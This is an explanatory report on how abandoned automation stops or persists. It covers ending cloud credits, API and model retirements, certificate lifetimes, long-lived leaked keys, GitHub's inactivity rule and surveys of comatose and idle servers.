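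A single setting can determine whether a machine keeps running after a free trial ends. Azure gives new customers $200 of credit for 30 days and then disables the subscription, so a forgotten test machine stops without producing a bill. But if the customer removes the spending limit during the trial, the account converts to paid use when the trial ends, and the same machine could run until the card failed. In *Account suspended*, an AWS customer reports that a website had been offline since 14 March 2026, after the account's free credits ran out.

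Even a free plan with no end date can end when the provider stops offering it. Heroku, a hosting company owned by Salesforce, announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans and begin shutting down free machines and databases on 28 November. Users had about three months to choose a paid plan or move elsewhere, but an abandoned bot had nobody to do either, and possibly no card on file to charge. Twitter later began charging for API access, which created a similar problem for bots that had a server but relied on the free API.

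## What happens when an interface changes or is withdrawn

A bot with a valid payment card on file can still stop working if a service it calls changes. Its code relies on details of each service, such as the address for requests, the names of the fields in a reply and whether access is free. It also relies on a particular version of its programming language and libraries. If any of these changes, the program can fail even though nobody has edited it.

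### One request before and after a change

Suppose the weather bot sends the same request every morning:

```
GET /forecast?city=Leeds
```

One night, the weather company renames a field in its replies:

```
Before:  {"temp": 15, "rain": 0.2}
After:   {"temperature": 15, "rain": 0.2}
```

Both replies contain a correct forecast, but the bot's code looks for a field named "temp" that is no longer there. What happens next depends on how the hobbyist wrote the code. If it reads the field without checking that it exists, the program stops with an error and posts nothing. If it fills in zero whenever a number is missing, a common precaution against gaps in data, the bot reports 0°C in Leeds every morning. Readers might not notice the error until the weather warms.

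Stopping with an error is a loud failure, which at least leaves a record, although on an abandoned server that record is a log file nobody opens. Posting 0°C is a silent failure, meaning the program appears to work but its output is wrong. It can mislead readers for as long as someone pays for the server.

| Change | What happens if nobody updates the program | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
| An address moves | Requests to the old address fail unless the provider forwards them | Usually loud |
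| A field gets a new name or unit | The program misses the value or misreads it | Either |
| The provider switches off a version | Requests to that version fail | Usually loud |
| Free access ends | The provider refuses requests from accounts that don't pay | Usually loud |
| A library or language version loses support | Nothing at first, but the program may break when something forces an upgrade | Either |

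### Why Taverna workflows broke

*Why workflows break*, by Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012), was one of the first studies to sort such failures by cause. It examined scientific workflows, which are chains of steps that pass data from one tool to the next. The workflows were made with Taverna, a program popular with biologists from the mid-2000s until about 2015, which let them build workflows that called databases and web services at other institutions. They came from myExperiment, then the largest public repository of its kind. As many as 80% either would not run or no longer gave the same results. Among workflows from 2007 to 2009, the failure rate was above 80% (Zaman, Naha and colleagues, *CodeR3*, 2025).

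Hettne, Wolstencroft and colleagues, in *Best practices for workflow design*, list the four main causes:

- unreliable third-party resources
- missing example data
- a missing execution environment, meaning the software that the workflow needs around it
- descriptions too thin for another scientist to follow

Zaman and colleagues attributed 50% of the decay to third-party resources. Some web services had closed, some databases could not be reached, and other services still responded but worked differently.

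If outside services caused half of the failures, they broke about 40% of the workflows in the sample. The oldest workflows were about five years old, so a 40% loss implies a hazard rate of at least 0.10 per year from outside services alone. This estimate is rough because the 50% may be a share of the recorded causes rather than of the workflows. It is higher than the rate at which scientific web tools disappeared for all reasons together, which was about 7% a year. The difference fits the series model, since one workflow may call several services.

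The overall figure of 80% is too high for abandoned automation because it includes workflows published without sample data or instructions. A stranger would have found these hard to run even on the day they were published, so the problem is missing documentation rather than a later change in their environment. A bot that has been running for months already has its inputs and doesn't need instructions. The third-party failures are more relevant, because bots depend on outside services in much the same way.

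Failures caused by third-party services are the hardest to prevent. Hettne and colleagues thought that careful design could avoid all the other causes, but that designers could not control third-party services. They planned monthly tests of their own workflows and answered emails from users who reported that a service was down, but an abandoned program has nobody to run tests or answer reports.

One of the broken workflows simply took a gene's identification number and looked up the gene's biological pathways in KEGG, a reference database. Zaman and colleagues explain that it no longer runs because providers withdrew or changed the remote services and the structure of the data changed. KEGG still exists, and a rebuilt version of the workflow retrieved the pathway for gene 7124, so the information was still available after the old interface was gone.

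Taverna itself later became another cause of failure. Its community voted in 2020 to retire it, according to eScience Lab's *Apache Taverna*, and nobody actively maintains the code now. Even if all of a workflow's outside services still worked, running it would require a scientist willing to install the old program.

### Newer tests of workflows and notebooks

Later studies of scientific code also found high failure rates, but outside services caused a smaller share of the failures. *Automatic Reproduction of Workflows in the Snakemake Workflow Catalog and nf-core Registries* (Grayson, Marinov and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of workflows built with two of the systems that replaced Taverna. In the nf-core collection, 51% ran without crashing, compared with 11% in the Snakemake catalogue.

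Much of this gap probably comes from how the workflows were tested rather than from decay. Workflows in nf-core usually come with a standard test that anyone can start in the same way. The Snakemake catalogue has no place for an example command, so the researchers used a default one, and many workflows failed because it gave them no data. The study also counted a workflow as successful if it finished, even if its output was wrong.

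Outdated components were common in Galaxy, another workflow system. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* (2023) found that 12.38% of the workflows it examined contained at least one deprecated tool, and that 39.09% needed tool updates before anyone could reuse them.

Jupyter notebooks allow a better check for silent failures. These documents store code together with its original output, so researchers can rerun the code and compare the results. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, started with 27,271 notebooks and tried to rerun 15,817 that were written in Python and came with a list of the libraries they needed.

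| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Python notebooks with a list of libraries | 15,817 |
| All listed libraries installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 1,203 |
| Gave the original results | 879 |
| Ran but gave different results | 324 |

More than a quarter of the notebooks that ran without errors, 324 in all, therefore gave different results. Not all of those results were wrong. A follow-up study, *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026), found that 114 of 443 notebooks contained code whose output can change from one run to the next, for example because it draws random numbers or reads the clock. The 324 are better treated as an upper limit on silent failures in the original sample.

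The follow-up also tested whether containers would help. A container packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it depends less on the computer it runs on. Samuel and colleagues built one automatically for each project. This solved the installation problem in 64 of 96 projects where it had occurred before, but only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without errors. Among the 384 that failed, the most common errors were a missing software module (172 cases) and a missing file (93).

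Many authors had not recorded which library versions they used. Of the 116 projects, 79 had no standard list of requirements, so the researchers' program had to identify the libraries from the code, which gives their names but not their versions. Installing a recent version can then break a notebook that calls a function since removed, as Samuel and colleagues found with scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. They also warn that containers cannot prevent dead links, expired API keys or the closure of cloud services.

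In a smaller test, *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) found that only two of 19 notebooks were fully reproducible. Of the 15 that clearly were not, 11 lacked data files and four had problems with modules or incompatible libraries. As with Taverna's missing examples, many of these notebooks may never have worked on anyone else's computer.

### Old libraries on old machines

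These studies tested old code on new machines, whereas an abandoned bot normally stays on the machine where it already works. When a library or language version loses support, its maintainers stop fixing security faults, but the bot can keep using its old copy for years. The notebook failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a running bot breaks, though they better indicate whether it would still work if someone had to move it.

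Python shows how abrupt such a move can be. In Python 2, a program could display a message with this line:

```
print "Rain today"
```

Python 2 let a program print a message without putting it in parentheses, but Python 3 rejects this as a syntax error. Samuel and colleagues tested some notebooks from the Python 2.7 era in containers that used Python 3.10, and their paper lists this mismatch among its limitations. An abandoned bot written in Python 2 would fail in the same way if its hosting company moved it to a system that had only Python 3.

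### Twitter ends free access

On 1 February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API on 9 February. TechRadar's *Twitter API no longer free as platform will begin charging, angering developers* reported that the change covered both versions of the API then in use. Switching a bot from one version to the other would therefore not have kept its access free. Twitter said a paid basic plan would replace free access but gave no price. Vice's *Twitter’s Latest Chaotic Move Will Kill the Site’s Best Bots* reported that until then users had a free package of up to 250 requests a month and could buy premium packages for $149 to $2,499.

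Elon Musk, who had taken over the company the previous October, gave a reason the next day. He wrote that scammers and "opinion manipulators" were abusing the free API, and that charging about $100 a month and verifying users' identities would greatly improve matters, according to Social Media Today (2023). That fee might deter someone running thousands of spam accounts, but it would also be a large new expense for a hobbyist whose bot earned nothing.

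Many of the affected bots posted on a fixed schedule. According to Tubefilter (2023), their owners often used third-party software to connect them to Twitter and schedule their posts. One of the best known, @PossumEveryHour, posted a picture of an opossum every hour and had more than 579,000 followers. The Daily Dot quoted the account's announcement that it would stop on 9 February because its owner did not intend to pay. The owner invited followers to a Mastodon version instead. Gizmodo expected the change to end other useful bots, including one that reported sewage discharges into New York City's waterways and one that colourised old photographs.

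The deadline then moved, and *Twitter’s API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) gave 13 February as the expected date. It added that many researchers would also lose the data they used to study misinformation and hate speech. Musk promised a free exemption for bots with good content, but in the spring Twitter still suspended popular bots, including the hourly possum account.

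X now charges much less for a small bot than the $100 a month Musk proposed. At the August 2026 rate of $0.015 for a plain post, a bot that posts hourly would cost about $11 a month, or $131 a year, assuming a post with a picture costs the same. X's $10 voucher would have covered 28 days of those posts.

The news reports from February 2023 name individual bots but don't count how many stopped. Musk's remark that a spammer could easily create 100,000 bots is not an estimate of how many programs the change affected. The bots in the news are also a poor sample of abandoned automation, because their owners learned of the change within days and decided what to do. The owner of @PossumEveryHour chose not to pay and had somewhere else to post. A forgotten bot would not have posted a farewell, and could have kept sending hourly requests that the interface refused.

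### AI models with retirement dates

Most AI agents send their requests to a model on a provider's computers, and each request specifies the model by name. The provider can withdraw that model, and the large providers now do so on published dates. Once a retirement is announced, a program pinned to that model, meaning that its code always requests it, must be updated before the retirement date to keep working.

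Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. For every retirement it announced in 2026 with a date, it gave 60 to 62 days' notice. After the retirement date, a request for the model returns error 404, the standard web code for something the server cannot find.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months' notice for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Once a model has shut down, the standard API no longer accepts requests for it.

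Changing the model's name may not be enough to repair the program. Suppose the hobbyist's bot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write its one-line forecast, with a temperature setting of 0.2, which controls how much the model's wording varies. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. But Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, even if the program uses an older version of the API.

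| Model in the request | Temperature | Date | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 29 November | The forecast text |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 1 December | Error 404: model not found |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.2 | 1 December | Error 400: invalid request |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Left out | 1 December | The forecast text, if the rest of the request is still valid |

The first two rows show the same request, two days apart. An owner who replaced only the model's name would get a different error and also have to remove the temperature setting. An abandoned bot would keep getting the error in the second row.

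Recent models have not lasted long. Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months, counting from the date in its full name, 29 September 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. The oldest version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's current list will have lasted about 29 months when it is shut down in January 2027. A program pinned to one of these models would stop within its first three years, even if its server and payment card kept working. By comparison, half of the scientific web tools in the Kern survey were still reachable after ten years.

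Providers may give less notice than they have published. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. A developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI's list does not include a reason for the shorter period.

Both companies email customers using a model that is about to be retired. OpenAI also lets programs look up a model's shutdown date through the API, but this would not help the hobbyist's bot unless its code could already check the date and choose another model.

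Companies that sit between the program and the model add their own rules. DigitalOcean, which hosts models as well as servers, normally gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model. A week before retirement, it removes the model from its control panel but still accepts requests for it, so a running program keeps working until the last day. It may change this timetable for Anthropic and OpenAI models to match those companies' schedules.

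Make is a service for building automations without much code. Its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date, and suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic guarantees Sonnet 4.6 only until 17 February 2027, so an owner who made the change in June and then forgot about the automation could be sure the new model would stay available for only eight more months.

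Some providers avoid the sudden stop by replacing the model themselves. According to Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. A program upgraded this way can keep running without its owner, but nobody has tested it on the new model. If the old model always wrote "-3" and the new one writes "minus three", a later step that expects a number could fail or misread the temperature, and the error may go unnoticed. If the program is pinned to the old model instead, it will probably fail visibly on a known date.

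An agent can also lose other parts of its setup while its model is still available. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, to close on 30 November 2026, along with a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. Developers who kept an agent's instructions there had to move them into their own code. OpenAI shuts down customised models together with the models they are based on, so a customised version of GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's self-service training system stops accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January, so the owner will not be able to train a replacement there once the model has stopped.

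## Expiring credentials and shutdowns for inactivity

A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves a program may use a service. Some credentials stop working on a fixed date, while others work until somebody cancels them. An attentive owner may barely notice the difference, but an abandoned program could stop within weeks with the first kind and run for years with the second.

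### What happens when a certificate expires

Suppose the hobbyist gets the TLS certificate for the weather bot's web page from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority. A program on the server, called the client, requests the certificate and has to prove that it controls the bot's domain. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* names three ways to do this. The client can place a code on the website, add one to the domain's DNS records (the public entries that connect a domain name to a server), or respond correctly to a test connection. Let's Encrypt checks the result and issues a certificate that lasts 90 days.

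If that certificate starts on 1 March, it runs out on 30 May. If it isn't replaced by then, browsers show visitors a warning instead of the page, and most other programs refuse to connect. The server still starts the bot every morning, and the social network still publishes the bot's one-line forecast, but the link in each post now leads to the warning.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why certificates have an end date. The Forum is a voluntary group of certificate issuers and the companies, such as browser makers, whose software checks certificates. A certificate records facts that were true on the day it was issued, and they become less reliable over time. For example, if an owner let a domain lapse and a stranger registered it, the old owner would still hold a valid certificate for the stranger's site. An end date limits how long that can last and how much damage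 an issuer's mistake can do. It also makes it easier to replace weak cryptography across the internet.

Issuers can revoke a certificate before it expires, but revocation works poorly in practice. The browser has to check with another server whether the certificate is still good, and those requests can be slow or fail. Someone also has to discover the problem and act on it, and the Forum notes that issuers don't always revoke bad certificates on time. By contrast, the browser needs only a clock to check an end date. The ballot therefore calls the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable", and it works just as well when the site's owner has disappeared.

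### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39, and by 2025 the limit was 398 days. In April 2025, 25 of the 30 participating issuers voted to reduce it in stages to 47 days, and the other five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The change took effect on 16 May 2025, according to *Results of Review Period* (Zacharopoulos, 2025), and the schedule was still part of the Forum's rules in July 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026).

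The table combines the industry dates from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) with Let's Encrypt's timetable for users who keep its default settings.

| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
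| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Each new limit applies only to certificates issued after it takes effect. Some issuers move a little early. DigiCert cut its maximum to 199 days on 24 February 2026 and will cut it to 99 on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt has offered optional 45-day certificates since May 2026.

The ballot also reduces how long issuers can reuse proof of domain control, from up to 398 days to 10 days by March 2029. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own limit from 30 days to seven hours. Almost every renewal will then need a new proof, so the client will need working access to the website or its DNS records each time.

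### How many renewals a program has to survive

If the owner of an abandoned site renewed its certificate by hand, the site will stop working properly when that certificate expires. Under the old limit, that could be as long as 398 days after the last renewal. From March 2029, it will be at most 47 days.

The calculation is different if renewals usually succeed. Suppose each renewal has a chance p of a failure that nobody repairs. The chance of getting through n renewals is then

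S = (1 − p)ⁿ

Five years contain 1,826 days, so n is roughly 1,826 divided by the certificate's lifetime. With p set at 1% for illustration, the results are:

| Lifetime | Renewals in five years | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | About 5 | 95% |
| 200 days | About 9 | 91% |
| 100 days | About 18 | 83% |
| 47 days | About 39 | 68% |

To keep the 95% chance with 47-day certificates, the failure rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 renewals to about 1 in 780. A person who has to remember the date is unlikely to be that reliable, but a scheduled program might be.

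The Forum expects shorter lifetimes to encourage more automatic renewal, although it calls this a side benefit. Let's Encrypt already advises against renewing by hand. Automatic renewal doesn't need the owner's attention, so an abandoned site can keep renewing its certificate for as long as the setup works. Shorter lifetimes quickly stop neglected sites that renew by hand, but by encouraging automation they may leave more neglected sites running on automatic renewal.

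Automatic renewals also don't fail independently of one another. A client that worked last month will probably work this month unless something around it has changed, such as the DNS company's interface, so the chance of failure per year is a better measure than the chance per renewal. If a client has a 2% chance each year of breaking for good, about 90% of clients will last five years whether certificates last 398 days or 47. A shorter certificate lifetime mainly means that visitors see the failure sooner.

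Automated renewal also makes the certificate depend on the domain and the server. The client can't prove that it controls the domain if the domain lapses, and it can't run if the server loses power because of an unpaid bill. The certificate adds little separate risk, because the failures that stop its renewal would usually have stopped the website anyway.

### When automatic renewal becomes outdated

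The shorter lifetimes can break an old renewal script. Let's Encrypt warns that renewing every 60 days will no longer be enough when certificates last 45 days.

| Default certificate | Certificate's position when a 60-day script renews it |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days left |
| 64 days | 4 days left |
| 45 days | Expired 15 days earlier |

After February 2028, a site with such a script would have an expired certificate for 15 days out of every 60. The script can still obtain a new certificate after the old one expires, so the site would recover, then fail again 45 days later. Someone who checked while the certificate was valid would find nothing wrong. This is environmental decay in the strict sense, since the same script worked with 90-day certificates.

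Let's Encrypt recommends ACME Renewal Information, which tells the client when to renew. Without it, the client should renew about two thirds of the way through the certificate's life. A 45-day certificate would then be renewed every 30 days, leaving 15 days to retry if the first attempt fails, while a 90-day certificate leaves 30. A temporary fault that lasts three weeks would therefore be harmless under the current 90-day default but would take the site offline under the later 45-day default.

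Let's Encrypt is also working with the industry on a method in which the owner would add one permanent DNS entry, and the client could refer to it at every renewal without changing it. Unattended sites would no longer need a working connection to the DNS company's controls, but the owner would have to set up the method before abandoning the site. Let's Encrypt expected it to be available in 2026.

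AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the voting statement of TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate issuer that abstained. TWCA called the cut in maximum certificate lifetime from 100 to 47 days "too drastic" and feared that sites unable to automate would give up secure connections. Browsers give only a mild warning about unencrypted pages, so an owner might prefer dropping encryption to having an expired certificate. But someone has to make that change, so an abandoned site would keep its expired certificate.

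### The end of expiry emails

Let's Encrypt used to email owners before their certificates expired, but it stopped on 4 June 2025. Aas gives four reasons in *Expiration Notification Service Has Ended*. More users had set up reliable automatic renewal, the emails required Let's Encrypt to keep millions of addresses, they cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, and they made its systems more complicated. Let's Encrypt has deleted the addresses it held for this purpose and suggests other monitoring services, including one free for up to 250 certificates.

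The end of expiry emails makes no difference if a program's owner has gone, but it matters more if the owner has stopped watching and would still fix the program if asked. When Kern and colleagues emailed the owners of broken scientific web tools, about half of the tools came back. An expiry email could have the same effect, and it arrived before anything had failed. The replacement services reach only owners who sign up, and those owners are still paying attention.

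Aas doesn't say how many certificates expired by accident before or after the change, so the effect of the change on abandoned sites is unknown. A simple before-and-after comparison would also be misleading because automatic renewal grew.

### Access tokens and API keys

Each provider sets its own rules for tokens and keys, so they vary much more than the rules for certificates, as the 60-day Threads token and the open-ended Mastodon token showed. The access keys that programs use to reach AWS also have no automatic end date. According to eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026), they can remain valid until someone revokes them, even after the application that used them is retired.

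Once expired, a refreshable token is also harder to replace than a certificate. If the hobbyist's server is off for three months, its client can get a new certificate as soon as the server returns. By then the Threads token will have expired and can't be refreshed, so the hobbyist would have to authorise the bot again. An unpaid bill could therefore end the bot's posting for good, even if someone later paid it and restarted the server.

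Keys without end dates remove this deadline. Security researchers have measured how long some of these keys last by finding ones that were published by mistake and checking whether they still work. Programmers often make this mistake, usually by leaving keys in public code.

The largest recent test of AWS keys is Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). The company, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, had collected 64,024 keys that worked when its scanners first found them between August 2022 and August 2026. On 10 August 2026, it retested the 10,616 for which it had complete details, and 9,308 (88%) still worked. AWS disclosed the creation dates of 2,903 working keys. Their median age was five years, and the oldest was 17.4 years old. Only 13.7% of them had a newer key alongside them, which might mean someone had begun to replace them.

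The five-year median covers only keys that had survived and leaves out every key an owner had already cancelled, so it isn't the lifetime of a typical key. The 88% is also hard to turn into a yearly rate, because some keys had been public for four years and others for only a few weeks.

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, another security company, comes closer to a survival curve. GitGuardian retested passwords, keys and other secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so at most about 9% of the secrets still working in January 2025 stopped working over the next year. That is close to the 7% yearly rate at which scientific web tools disappeared.

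The losses seem to be faster soon after a leak. GitGuardian also reports results by year of discovery:

| Year GitGuardian found the secret | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The 2025 group had already lost 23% of its secrets, although they had been public for only about six months on average, assuming the leaks were spread evenly over the year. Owners who cancel a leaked key probably do so quickly, and many keys that survive the first year have nobody looking after them. If so, the hazard rate for keys falls with age, whereas the rate for scientific web tools seemed to rise. However, the four groups contain different secrets, so changes in what people leaked may explain some of the pattern.

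Leaked keys should, if anything, have shorter lives than forgotten keys that stayed private, because their owners may be warned. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million alerts about leaks in 2025. According to Techzine, AWS also warns customers when it finds an exposed key and can restrict the key's permissions, but customers have to replace it themselves. Of the 7,590 working user keys that Truffle Security examined for permissions, 929 carried such a restriction, and AWS had applied 112 of those restrictions at least three years earlier. However, people who publish their keys by mistake may be worse than average at replacing them.

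According to GitGuardian, one reason even careful companies leave old keys alone is that a key may have been copied into several programs and shared with other teams, and replacing it could break any of them. When nobody knows everything that uses a key, leaving it in place is the easiest way to avoid an outage. An abandoned program's key may therefore stay valid because the company fears that replacing it would break something important.

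Certificates expire on a set date even if their owners do nothing. GitGuardian and Google examined a million leaked private keys, the secret files that servers use with their certificates, and matched 4.5% of them, about 45,000, to trusted certificates. About half of those keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but by September 2025 only 2,600 of the matched certificates were still valid. Most of the others had probably just expired. GitGuardian then sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The certificate issuers eventually revoked the remaining certificates.

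### Former employees' tokens and old company keys

Companies never revoke 91% of former employees' tokens, according to a widely repeated figure from Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025). Entro sells software for managing such credentials, and it drew on data from its own customers, surveys and other companies' reports. The report doesn't give the number of tokens or companies behind the 91%, or how long after the employees left anyone checked. Entro also acknowledges that its customers may not be representative. The figure is reasonable evidence that companies often forget to revoke tokens, but it is too poorly documented to use as a rate.

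Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports on keys in use at companies whether or not they have leaked. In 2025, 59% of AWS users had an access key more than a year old, according to Datadog (2025). (A "user" here is an identity within an AWS account and often belongs to a program.) The company's next report shows how the share with keys more than three years old has changed:

| Type of identity | 2023 | 2026 |
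|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 20% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | About 17% | About 29% |

In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the share for Microsoft's equivalent peaked at about 17% in 2024, then fell to about 13%. Old keys are therefore becoming more common at two of the three big cloud companies, while certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. Many of these keys will belong to programs that people still maintain, so the figures measure how often companies leave keys unchanged, not how often they abandon programs.

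Some keys are much older. Entro Security's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* found in the first half of 2025 that more than 2% of active secrets were over ten years old. Few of the weather bot's other dependencies would last that long without attention.

A key can still work when no program is using it. Truffle Security could read the July 2026 spending of 1,059 accounts behind leaked keys, and the median was three cents. The company concludes that the typical key opens an abandoned experiment that costs its owner nothing. Most of those accounts had either nothing running or only programs that fit within AWS's free allowances. Nine accounts, however, spent more than $10,000 that month.

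Ordinary abandoned automation with a permanent key won't stop because the key expires, but it can still stop for other reasons. Permanent keys can also produce orphaned agents, which are AI agents whose credentials still work after their owner has left or lost track of them.

### Jobs that stop because nobody seems to use them

An inactivity rule is a provider's policy of switching off accounts or jobs that show no sign of human use. Unlike the expiry date on a card or certificate, it specifically targets neglect. GitHub, a service where programmers store code in projects called repositories, has such a rule. GitHub can also run a project's code on a schedule, so the hobbyist could have put the weather bot there instead of renting a server.

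GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow* states that GitHub disables scheduled jobs in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity, to prevent unnecessary runs. A job's own runs evidently don't count as activity, because otherwise a daily job would never reach the limit. If someone copies a public repository, GitHub disables the copy's scheduled jobs from the start. An owner who notices that a job has stopped can turn it back on in the project's settings.

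Under this rule, the weather bot would stop 60 days after the hobbyist's last activity in the repository, even if every dependency still worked. The rule would usually stop a free bot on GitHub long before random changes did, since those changes gave the earlier example an average life of 1.9 years.

GitHub's inactivity rule also stops programs that nobody has abandoned. A short script may need no fixes or additions even though people read its results every day. GitHub measures activity in the repository, which is easier to observe than whether anyone still wants the job to run.

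Some users therefore wrote tools to reset the 60-day timer. Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* lists 1,042 repositories that relied on one of these tools, and devops-actions' *Keepalive Workflow* (2024) gives a figure of 2,736 for August 2024. Fewer people were involved, since several accounts appear many times in the list. Using the tool shows only that someone wanted a job to continue without regular work on the code, not that the project was abandoned.

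GitHub disabled that tool, according to user comments below Gautam Krishna R's *How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers*, the post in which the tool's author introduced it. A user who had relied on the tool for about a year complained about the shutdown. The author didn't dispute it and warned that the user's planned substitute might also breach GitHub's terms of service. Another commenter, referring to a reply from GitHub that the author had shared, thought the company had acted because people could use the tool for jobs that placed a heavy load on its systems.

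Projects that used the tool depended on one more thing that someone else controlled. Once the tool was gone, the 60-day rule could again apply to any project that nobody maintained.

Users who try to avoid an inactivity rule may also lose more than the job they wanted to keep running. In *Account Locked (tanmaydesai07)*, a post on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and small applications, a student asked about a locked account and apologised for keeping free applications awake around the clock. The student believed that this had broken the rules for free computing and caused the lock. The post is only one user's version of events, but if the explanation is right, the student lost access to everything in the account by trying to keep a few prototypes running.

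Organisations set inactivity rules for their own projects too. The UK's Ministry of Justice runs a daily scheduled job on GitHub that archives repositories that have been inactive for 18 months. Archiving preserves the code but stops its scheduled jobs. Staff can add a repository to a list of exceptions so that a finished but useful program can keep running.

How a provider defines activity can matter more than the length of its inactivity limit. Google Cloud may spare a project without an owner from deletion if its logs show API activity, which a forgotten program can produce just by running. GitHub turns off a job's schedule if nobody has changed the code for 60 days, even if the job runs successfully every day.

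## Why some abandoned programs keep running

A company that owns its servers may have no equivalent of GitHub's 60-day rule. It also pays no monthly hosting charge, so a declined card can't shut the servers down. They can stay on long after their last user has gone. Surveys of such servers are the strongest evidence against the idea that abandoned automation mostly stops.

### Comatose servers

*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) estimated that about 25% of physical servers were comatose at companies that had done nothing to remove comatose ones. The figure was about 30% for virtual machines, several of which can share one physical server. The samples included more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines (Koomey, *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*).

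Monitoring software took readings every five minutes and grouped them into quarter-hours. A machine was comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for at least six months. It was active if it showed activity in at least 5% of the quarter-hours, and idle if it fell between the two. (The paper puts the number of quarter-hours in six months at 5,760, which is only 60 days' worth, so the period behind the 5% test is unclear.)

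Under this definition, the weather bot's server would count as idle rather than comatose, because the bot runs briefly once a day and would show activity in one of the day's 96 quarter-hours, or about 1%. The comatose share therefore leaves out abandoned programs that still do something. Programs on comatose servers have finished, crashed or stopped receiving requests. The survey is good evidence that companies keep machines on after the work has ended, but not that the work continues.

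The data came from TSO Logic, a company whose software finds unused machines. Its customers may not be typical, since some may have suspected waste before hiring the company. Koomey and Taylor did the study in their own time without outside funding, and advise caution about precise conclusions until much larger samples are available.

The overall figure of 25% leaves out the effect of a clean-up at four sites from the first year's sample. After those sites saw the evidence of their own unused servers, their share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% in a year. Including their results from after the clean-up would have given an overall figure of about 20%, so the 25% combines their earlier results with those from newly surveyed sites.

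If the number of servers had stayed the same, the fall from 34% to 8% would correspond to a hazard rate of ln(34 ÷ 8), or about 1.4 per year, and half of the comatose machines would have been removed in under six months. The rate is rough because some sites added servers, which lowers the comatose share even if nobody removes anything. Even so, the speed of the fall suggests that these machines had survived mainly because nobody knew about them. Koomey and Taylor note that many companies don't know how many servers they have.

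### Idle machines in the cloud

Companies that rent cloud machines pay for every minute, so they have more reason to look for forgotten ones. *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) covers over a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one large provider, with records from various periods between 2017 and 2023. Machines created in one week of 2022 lasted 2.5 days on average.

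The study classed a machine as idle if its processor use stayed below 10% of capacity over a week, ignoring the busiest 5% of the time. The weather bot's server would count as idle even while the bot posted correctly every morning, so the idle count includes small working programs that the comatose count leaves out.

Brand and colleagues examined how quickly firms shut down idle machines. Firms that used their cloud machines more efficiently than the median for their industry had a 37% chance of shutting one down on its first idle day, compared with 18% for the others. If the others shut down 18% of their remaining idle machines each day, fewer than three in 1,000 would still be running after a month.

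That result is hard to reconcile with 30% of virtual machines showing no activity for six months. Part of the difference may come from who owns the hardware, because an extra virtual machine on a company's own server doesn't add to a monthly bill. But the cloud calculation also covers only machines that stopped running before the study ended, so it leaves out idle machines that were still running when the records stopped, which are the ones most likely to have been forgotten.

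Forgotten machines may be harder to notice in a large organisation. The largest quarter of firms scored 6% lower than the smallest quarter at avoiding idle machines, and Brand and colleagues think this may be because larger firms have more trouble monitoring them.

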